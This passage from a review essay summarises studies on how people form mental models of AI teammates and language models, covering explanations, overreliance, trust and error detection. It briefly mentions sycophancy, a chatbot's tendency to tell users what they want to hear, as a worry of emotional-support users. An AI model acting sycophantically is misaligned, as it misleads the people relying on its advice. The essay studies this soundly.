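*Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025) extended the storm task to two AI agents. Eighty people had to place food and a generator where they would do the most good. One agent suggested where to put the food and the other where to put the generator, and participants could accept or override these suggestions. Each agent also combined the information on flooding and no-go zones into a single map for the participant.

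In the *compatible* condition, the agents processed this information in the same way and produced identical maps, which were wrong in six of the 12 tasks. In the *incompatible* condition, the agents' maps conflicted in six tasks because one map was wrong. Half the participants in each condition read an explanation of how the agents processed information and what errors this caused. The other half had to work it out for themselves.

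The explanation made no clear difference to scores when the agents were compatible. When the agents were incompatible, people who had read the explanation scored lower on average than people who had not. Those who had read it also decided faster, looked up less information, and reported less effort and mental demand. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the explanation at first gave its readers an "illusion of understanding", while the conflicting maps made people who had not read it more vigilant.

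They emphasise that only the people who had read the explanation improved significantly over the 12 tasks. That group improved by about 1.0 point per task and the others by about 0.6, but both figures are uncertain enough that the difference could easily be due to chance. A longer experiment would show whether the informed group catches up.

The explanation also led people to accept the agents' suggestions more often, but it did not help them tell good suggestions from bad ones, even though it described the agents more accurately. Narayanan and Feigh take this as a sign that the explanation did not cause blind compliance. It seemed to help people compare the agents. Without it, people who saw conflicting maps thought the food agent caused trouble more often than the other agent, although the two were equally reliable.

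The experiment cannot establish whether compatible agents are better to work with. A careful person could find the correct information when the maps conflicted, because one was right, but not when the maps were identical and wrong. The agents' "models" of each other were also only settings that made their maps match or differ, and neither agent had a model of the participant.

### Finding mismatches in what people say

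Questionnaires before or after a task cannot reveal the moment when teammates' models come apart. In 2026 Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, in *Are you with me?*, proposed looking for it in their conversation. They distinguish four kinds of mismatch:

- **False belief:** a belief that contradicts the known facts.
- **Unsupported belief:** a belief that neither the known facts nor a teammate's beliefs confirm or contradict.
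- **Belief contradiction:** one person believes something and a teammate believes the opposite.
- **Omission:** one person's model lacks something that a teammate believes.

Suppose a rescue worker called Lena asks a search drone whether a bridge is open, and the drone answers yes. Ten minutes later, its camera records a fallen tree across the bridge. The drone updates its map but does not message Lena because she has not asked again, so she tells an ambulance driver to take the bridge.

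| | The bridge | Drone's map | Lena's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the drone's answer | Open | Open | Open |
| After the tree falls | Blocked | Blocked | Open |
| If the drone reports the tree | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Once the tree falls, Lena's belief is false, it contradicts the drone's map, and her model omits the tree. A single unreported change can therefore fit three of the definitions. If the drone kept a record of what it had told Lena, it could compare that record with its map and send her a correction before she spoke to the driver.

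Kowalyshyn and Scheutz tested their method on 20 pairs of people, with no machine teammates. In a video game, a "spotter" held written descriptions of certain objects, and a "photographer" with better binoculars had to find them. Each pair played four eight-minute levels. A language model analysed transcripts of their conversations and found 1,447 mismatches, from 44 to 176 per pair. Most were omissions; false and unsupported beliefs were rare.

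To predict the number of mismatches in the last level, the researchers simply averaged the first three:

predicted mismatches in level 4 = (level 1 + level 2 + level 3) / 3

The formula would therefore predict 16 mismatches for a pair with 20, 16 and 12. Across the 20 pairs, the predicted and actual numbers had a correlation of 0.56. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz acknowledge that this may mean only that some pairs consistently have more mismatches than others. The formula also does not account for when mismatches occur within a level or whether one kind leads to another.

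The researchers compared mismatches with success at finding objects in only two pairs. The pair with fewer mismatches scored 8 points out of 19, and the other scored 5. This is too little evidence to show that the method can predict performance or detect harmful misunderstandings. Some omissions may be useful when teammates have different jobs, and a machine that reported every one could overwhelm its human teammate.

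### Whether a machine is a teammate

Some researchers object to calling these machines teammates. Narayanan and Feigh, citing Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, call the description "dubious" for most existing research, because the person and the AI system usually do the same job with the same information. For example, a doctor and a program that both predict which patients will return to hospital are more like two people giving opinions than like a surgeon and a nurse, who do different jobs.

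The word "teammate" may also raise expectations. In an overview of the field, Schmutz, Outland and colleagues report that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination and communication, and that trust tends to fall over time because people overestimate the system at first. Human teammates can usually tell when someone has misunderstood them, and a person might assume that a machine called a teammate can too.

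One reply is that team members need not be alike, because a team is a way of organising work. A definition quoted in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) requires common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. The repair robots on the spacecraft had their own roles and depended on the participant to switch off a tube before they could repair it. They shared the participant's goal if carrying out a goal that someone has given them counts as sharing it.

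That reply justifies studying how people and machines coordinate, but the studies would be just as informative if researchers called the machines tools. The word matters more to users. Someone in Lena's position who thinks of the drone as a teammate may take its silence to mean the bridge is still open.

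## What people believe about language models, 2023 to 2026

The search drone in the rescue example does one job, and Lena could learn its habits in a few weeks. It is harder to learn the habits of a *language model*, an AI system trained to produce text, such as the one behind a chatbot. A language model writes fluently, which until recently only people did. It will attempt almost anything a user can describe, so each user sees a small part of what it can do. Developers replace it often. It may also succeed at one task and fail at a similar-looking one.

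Even the people who build language models have to measure how unevenly they perform across tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own use of *agents*, language models that carry out long tasks on a computer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives some of the results. OpenAI estimated that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, in which a new model learns from data, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. An outsider would have no obvious reason to expect such a large gap.

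The success rates also rose quickly. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished 23% without human help in March 2026 and 46% in October. A researcher who learned in March to expect failure three times out of four would have been far too pessimistic by October.

People learn slowly from experience when each task is this long. The players who worked out Marvin's weaknesses on the assembly line saw the result of every decision immediately, over dozens of rounds. Someone who hands an agent half a day's work gets only a few results a week. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, gave participants eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. Participants assigned to the AI model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those assigned to Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot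 measured speed, so it doesn't show whether people with the better model were also better at judging what to hand over. Researchers could test this by asking participants to predict which steps the model would get right.

### From one answer to the next

Nobody can try a language model on every task, so people generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how they do this. Participants in their survey read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate:

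change in belief = estimate after seeing the other answer − estimate before

The questions came from 79 tasks that researchers use to test language models, in subjects such as mathematics, literature and law. The survey produced 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Someone who sees a model answer a college physics question might expect it to do elementary mathematics, but infer nothing about Japanese literature. Vafa and colleagues therefore concentrated on pairs that were more likely to change people's minds. They trained BERT, a small language model, on the survey answers. It could predict from the text when people would change their estimates, and did so better than larger and newer models.

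The trivia players in Kelly and colleagues' study seemed to generalise more widely. After an AI partner did badly in one topic, they lowered their estimates of it in all four. But they had watched it answer 12 questions at a time, which is much stronger evidence than a single answer.

Generalising can make a more capable model less useful. In an example from the paper, two models can both do arithmetic. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. After trying each model, a user correctly decides that A is good only for arithmetic, and wrongly decides that B is good at all mathematics. Suppose the user has ten questions of each kind and earns a point for each right answer:

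| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the user gives it | 10 | 30 |
| Right answers | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 10 |
| Score if each mistake costs half a point | 10 | 15 |
| Score if each mistake costs 3 points | 10 | −10 |

Model B answers correctly every question that Model A does, plus ten more, but users are worse off with Model B if each mistake loses them more than one point.

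Vafa and colleagues found a similar reversal in the models of the time. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes mattered little, but when mistakes mattered a lot, the largest models could do worse on the questions people would choose for them, because a short interaction made people overconfident. However, the researchers predicted people's beliefs from survey data and compared them with the models' answers, rather than having people choose tasks for a real model. Regular users also see far more than one answer. The study therefore explains how a stronger model can do worse on the tasks its users choose, but it is a poor guide to how often that happens with the models of 2026.

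### Machine, tool or companion

People's expectations of a language model may depend on what kind of thing they think it is. According to surveys cited in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people disagree about how conscious AI systems are and compare them to anything from tools to genies. Other research has found that some people see language models as helpful tools and others see them as suspicious actors. Surveys can't easily show where these beliefs come from, so Chen and colleagues tried to change them.

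A study in November 2024 recruited 470 American adults with no special knowledge of AI. One group watched a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. A second group watched a video that presented them as tools for particular tasks, a third watched one that presented them as companions with intentions of their own, and a fourth watched no video. Everyone then rated how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, on a seven-point scale.

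| Kind of capacity | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

People in every group thought language models could reason and remember but not feel much. The companion video raised both kinds of rating by about half a point. The increase remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers were not simply repeating what they had heard. The machine and tool videos did not change these beliefs, but people who watched any of the videos were more confident in their ratings than people who watched none (4.95 compared with 4.47).

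People who watched the companion video trusted a language model's output less than those who watched the tool video (4.31 compared with 4.77). Seeing the model as more human did not make people trust it more. The machine and tool videos made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted.

A second experiment, with 604 people in August 2025, tested whether the videos affected reliance. Participants answered eight hard questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to get from the mouth to the stomach. Each question came with an answer of about 100 words from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of the wrong answers and half of the right ones contained a contradiction. One answer included the claims that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that diving there is completely banned.

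Participants chose the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time. They agreed with 71% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Since each question had two possible answers, they were right on only about 20% of the questions that Theta got wrong. This is heavy overreliance, but the test was unusually hard because the questions were obscure and Theta got half of them wrong.

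People noticed contradictions, agreeing with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the inconsistent ones. The gap was larger among those who had watched the machine video, who agreed with 87% and 57%. But none of the videos clearly changed how much people relied on Theta overall.

The machine video made people warier of answers that contradicted themselves. This caution could not be expected to improve accuracy in the experiment, because a contradiction did not indicate that an answer was wrong. Contradictions are probably a better warning sign in ordinary use, but looking for them will not catch mistakes in answers that don't contradict themselves.

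Ten of the capacities appeared in both experiments, nine months apart. Ratings of the cognitive ones fell from 5.58 to 5.22, while ratings of the emotional ones hardly changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cognitive ratings fell because people had become more familiar with the technology. The researchers also screened participants by knowledge of AI in 2024 and by use of language models in 2025, which could account for some of the change.

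### Confiding in a chatbot

People have a lot at stake when they turn to a chatbot for support in distress, as many now do. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. The paper's own study followed 24 adults who sought emotional support from systems such as ChatGPT and Claude at least once a week. The participants kept a diary for two weeks, could share transcripts of their chats, and then gave an interview.

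All but two of the 24 participants described what Volpato and colleagues call an "artificial human" mental model, which combines human and mechanical qualities. They said the system felt like a friend or had a personality, but also that it processed information and had no feelings. One participant, called Syrl in the study, explained that the system does not understand what people say to it, but also called it "my friend, maybe like, you know, best friend". A questionnaire that asked whether chatbots are more like people or machines would miss this difference between how Syrl believed the system works and how Syrl felt when using it.

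Some of the mechanical beliefs made people trust the system more. Several participants thought it was objective because it wasn't human, although it learns from what humans write. Others felt safe from judgement because, as one put it, "it can't form opinions about you". But half of all participants worried about *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which is at odds with objectivity. Reminding people that they are talking to a machine might therefore do little to correct their trust, and could even strengthen it if they think machines are impartial.

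Seventeen participants had learned to shape the system's responses, for example by giving it more background or rewriting their instructions. One liked using it because "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond", and another trusted it a bit more because of the specific instructions they had given it. These participants had improved their functional models, so they could predict the system better, and predictability can build trust, as Muir expected with machines. But someone who trains a chatbot to be agreeable can learn to predict its replies very well and still be no better at judging its advice.

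Most participants did not believe everything they read. Twenty-one saw themselves as in control of the conversation, and many said they judged each response. Eleven checked the system's credibility, for instance by comparing its advice with what a doctor had told them. Eleven described a growing habit of using the system or a growing closeness to it. The study cannot show how common any of this is, because it recruited frequent users and excluded anyone taking medication for their mental health. People who had tried a chatbot for support and given up would not have qualified either.

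### Learning to spot a bad translation

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a partner may never find out whether the advice was good. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a task with a clearer result. An AI system translated spoken French into written English, and 45 people decided which sentences to accept and which to send to a professional translator. A separate program then used the English text to answer a question about the passage. Participants scored points as follows:

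- If the program answered correctly: 12 × the share of sentences they had accepted
- If the program answered wrongly: −6

A participant who corrected one sentence out of four, for example, earned 9 points for a right answer. Of the 16 passages, 11 contained a translation error that would make the program answer wrongly. With 12 points for each right answer and 6 lost for each wrong one, someone who accepted every sentence would therefore score 5 × 12 − 11 × 6 = −6. Someone who sent every sentence to the translator would score 0. Participants averaged 45 points, so they had some idea of where the system went wrong.

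People who spoke good or moderate French improved as they went along. Those with only basic French tended to ask for more and more corrections without choosing them any better. Participants quickly learned to suspect English that sounded incomplete or unnatural, and French that was noisy or had words that sound alike. They had the most trouble detecting errors linked to the topic. The system did worse on sport than on science, but few participants seem to have used the topic as a clue, even though they knew every passage would be about one or the other.

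So people noticed errors that left visible signs in the text, but largely missed that the system made more errors in some subjects than in others. This could become more of a problem as translation systems improve, since a mistranslation in perfect English has no such signs.

The researchers also tested two kinds of help, with 15 people in each group:

| Help | Average final score | Questions answered correctly |
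|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 65% |
| A written transcript of the French, as the system heard it | 49.8 | 68% |
| Highlighting on likely errors in the English | 38.5 | 70% |

Highlighting led to the most correct answers but the lowest scores, because people often sent off highlighted sentences whether or not the error affected the question. The program that produced the highlights also had access to a correct English version, which people who need a translation don't have.

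Han and colleagues conclude that the transcript was better for building mental models because it lets people see when the system has misheard something. But the benefit was uneven. People with moderate French averaged 30 points without help and 57 with the transcript, while fluent speakers averaged 71 without help and 54 with it. The researchers suggest that fluent speakers read the transcript instead of listening carefully. They report that their key results are statistically significant, but each of these averages comes from only five or six people.

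### The cover letters again

A transcript shows one step in how a system reached its answer. In the cover-letter experiment, Rismani and colleagues went further and explained to half their participants how the writing assistant worked. Those participants then wrote letters with more mistakes. How seriously to take this result depends on the details of the experiment.

Participants typed their letter and pressed a key whenever they wanted help. The assistant offered up to five ways to continue, and the experimenters had planted one spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. One video lasted four minutes and explained how to use the assistant. The other lasted nine minutes and also explained how a language model generates suggestions from the text so far and how the assistant filters them before showing them.

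The longer video taught people that the assistant filters its suggestions. In a quiz, 79% of those who saw it knew this, compared with 21% of the others. But 75% of people who saw the short video already knew, or guessed, that the assistant suggests a likely continuation of the last sentence. This is a small piece of evidence that even people who seldom use language models are now familiar with the basic idea.

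A grammar checker found about five errors per 300 words in the letters of people who had seen the short video, and roughly two more per 300 words in the other group's letters. The two averages were two-thirds of a standard deviation apart (*d* = 0.67).

In the short-video group, 15% of the suggestions people accepted contained a planted mistake, compared with 23% in the long-video group. Choosing at random would have resulted in 40%, so both groups avoided mistakes to some extent. In interviews, most people in both groups said they had noticed the mistakes. Some avoided those suggestions, and others accepted them and then corrected them.

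Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation led to overtrust, and one result supports this. People who saw the longer video rated the assistant as easier to use (4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.9), although the difference was not significant after correction for the number of ratings compared. But the long-video group did not request or accept significantly more suggestions, and both groups disagreed that the suggestions were error-free (average ratings of 2.1 and 1.7 out of 5). Another possibility, the researchers say, is that people who understood the assistant may have paid more attention to what a suggestion said than to how it was spelled.

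The groups also differed in ways unrelated to understanding. The longer video may have tired people. About a fifth of those who saw it answered incorrectly when asked whether the assistant used AI, while everyone who saw the short video answered correctly. The researchers think these participants misread the question, which would also suggest that their attention was flagging. Native speakers of English made up 67% of the short-video group and 42% of the long-video group. When the researchers adjusted for native language, the difference in how many flawed suggestions people accepted was no longer statistically significant (*p* = .07). They did not make the same adjustment when comparing errors in the finished letters.

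The experiment is weak evidence that understanding a system does harm. Each group had only 24 people, the tests on the accepted suggestions were exploratory, and the results of a pilot pointed the other way. The assistant also used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old by 2026.

The experiment was also a demanding test of whether understanding helps. The experimenters planted the mistakes by instructing the language model to rewrite finished suggestions to include an error, a step that was not part of the process the video described. So even someone who understood the video perfectly could not have worked out from it which suggestions to distrust.

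The longer video may also have helped people instruct the assistant. Those who saw it tended to write somewhat fuller instructions, such as asking it to "weave" particular jobs into the letter, while others wrote only a few keywords. However, their letters were no better.

### Whether to teach the workings or the failures

The best argument for teaching people how a language model works is that they will use it for tasks nobody has prepared them for. Kieras and Bovair's diagram let people work out procedures they hadn't been taught, and a language model has far more uses than a control panel. A description of how a language model generates text should also need much less revision than a list of its weaknesses. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so a list of their weaknesses from March would have been badly out of date by October.

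People can infer little about how a language model will do on a particular task from knowing that it produces likely text. They may still have no idea, for example, that an agent is good at monitoring a training run and bad at writing the code that serves a model, which OpenAI had to find out by measuring it. Kieras made the same complaint about explanations of text editors.

Telling people where a system fails is more direct, because it bears on their decision to accept an answer or check it. Cabrera and colleagues' short descriptions of an AI system's weak spots helped people make that decision. A single sentence could also have told the translation users that the system was worse at sport than at science, a pattern they found hard to notice themselves.

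But warnings have drawbacks. People may check too much in response, as they did when the translation software highlighted likely errors. They may also know about a weakness and do little about it, as some of the letter writers seem to have done. And developers can warn only about the failures they have found, while people use these systems for an enormous range of tasks.

Some facts about how a system works help people predict particular failures, and these may be the most useful to teach. For example, people who know that a language model can write a reference without looking it up can infer that a convincing reference may not exist. They can infer much less from knowing that a writing assistant filters its suggestions. By Kieras's standard, only the fact about references is worth learning.

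Rismani and colleagues would put less effort into explanations and more into designing the tool to show how good a suggestion is and prompt users to reflect on it. They also favour short explanations given when a user needs them, because a single lesson goes out of date as the system changes. The translation study is a reason to test such signals before relying on them, since its highlights improved people's answers but also led them to pay for many corrections they did not need.

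A fairer comparison would show four groups videos of equal length on how a system works, how it fails, both, or neither. Participants would then use the system on tasks where its mistakes are real rather than planted, and keep using it after an update that changes where it makes mistakes. People who had learned how it fails should do better at first. If knowing how the system works carries over to new situations, the performance of people who had learned this should drop less after the update.
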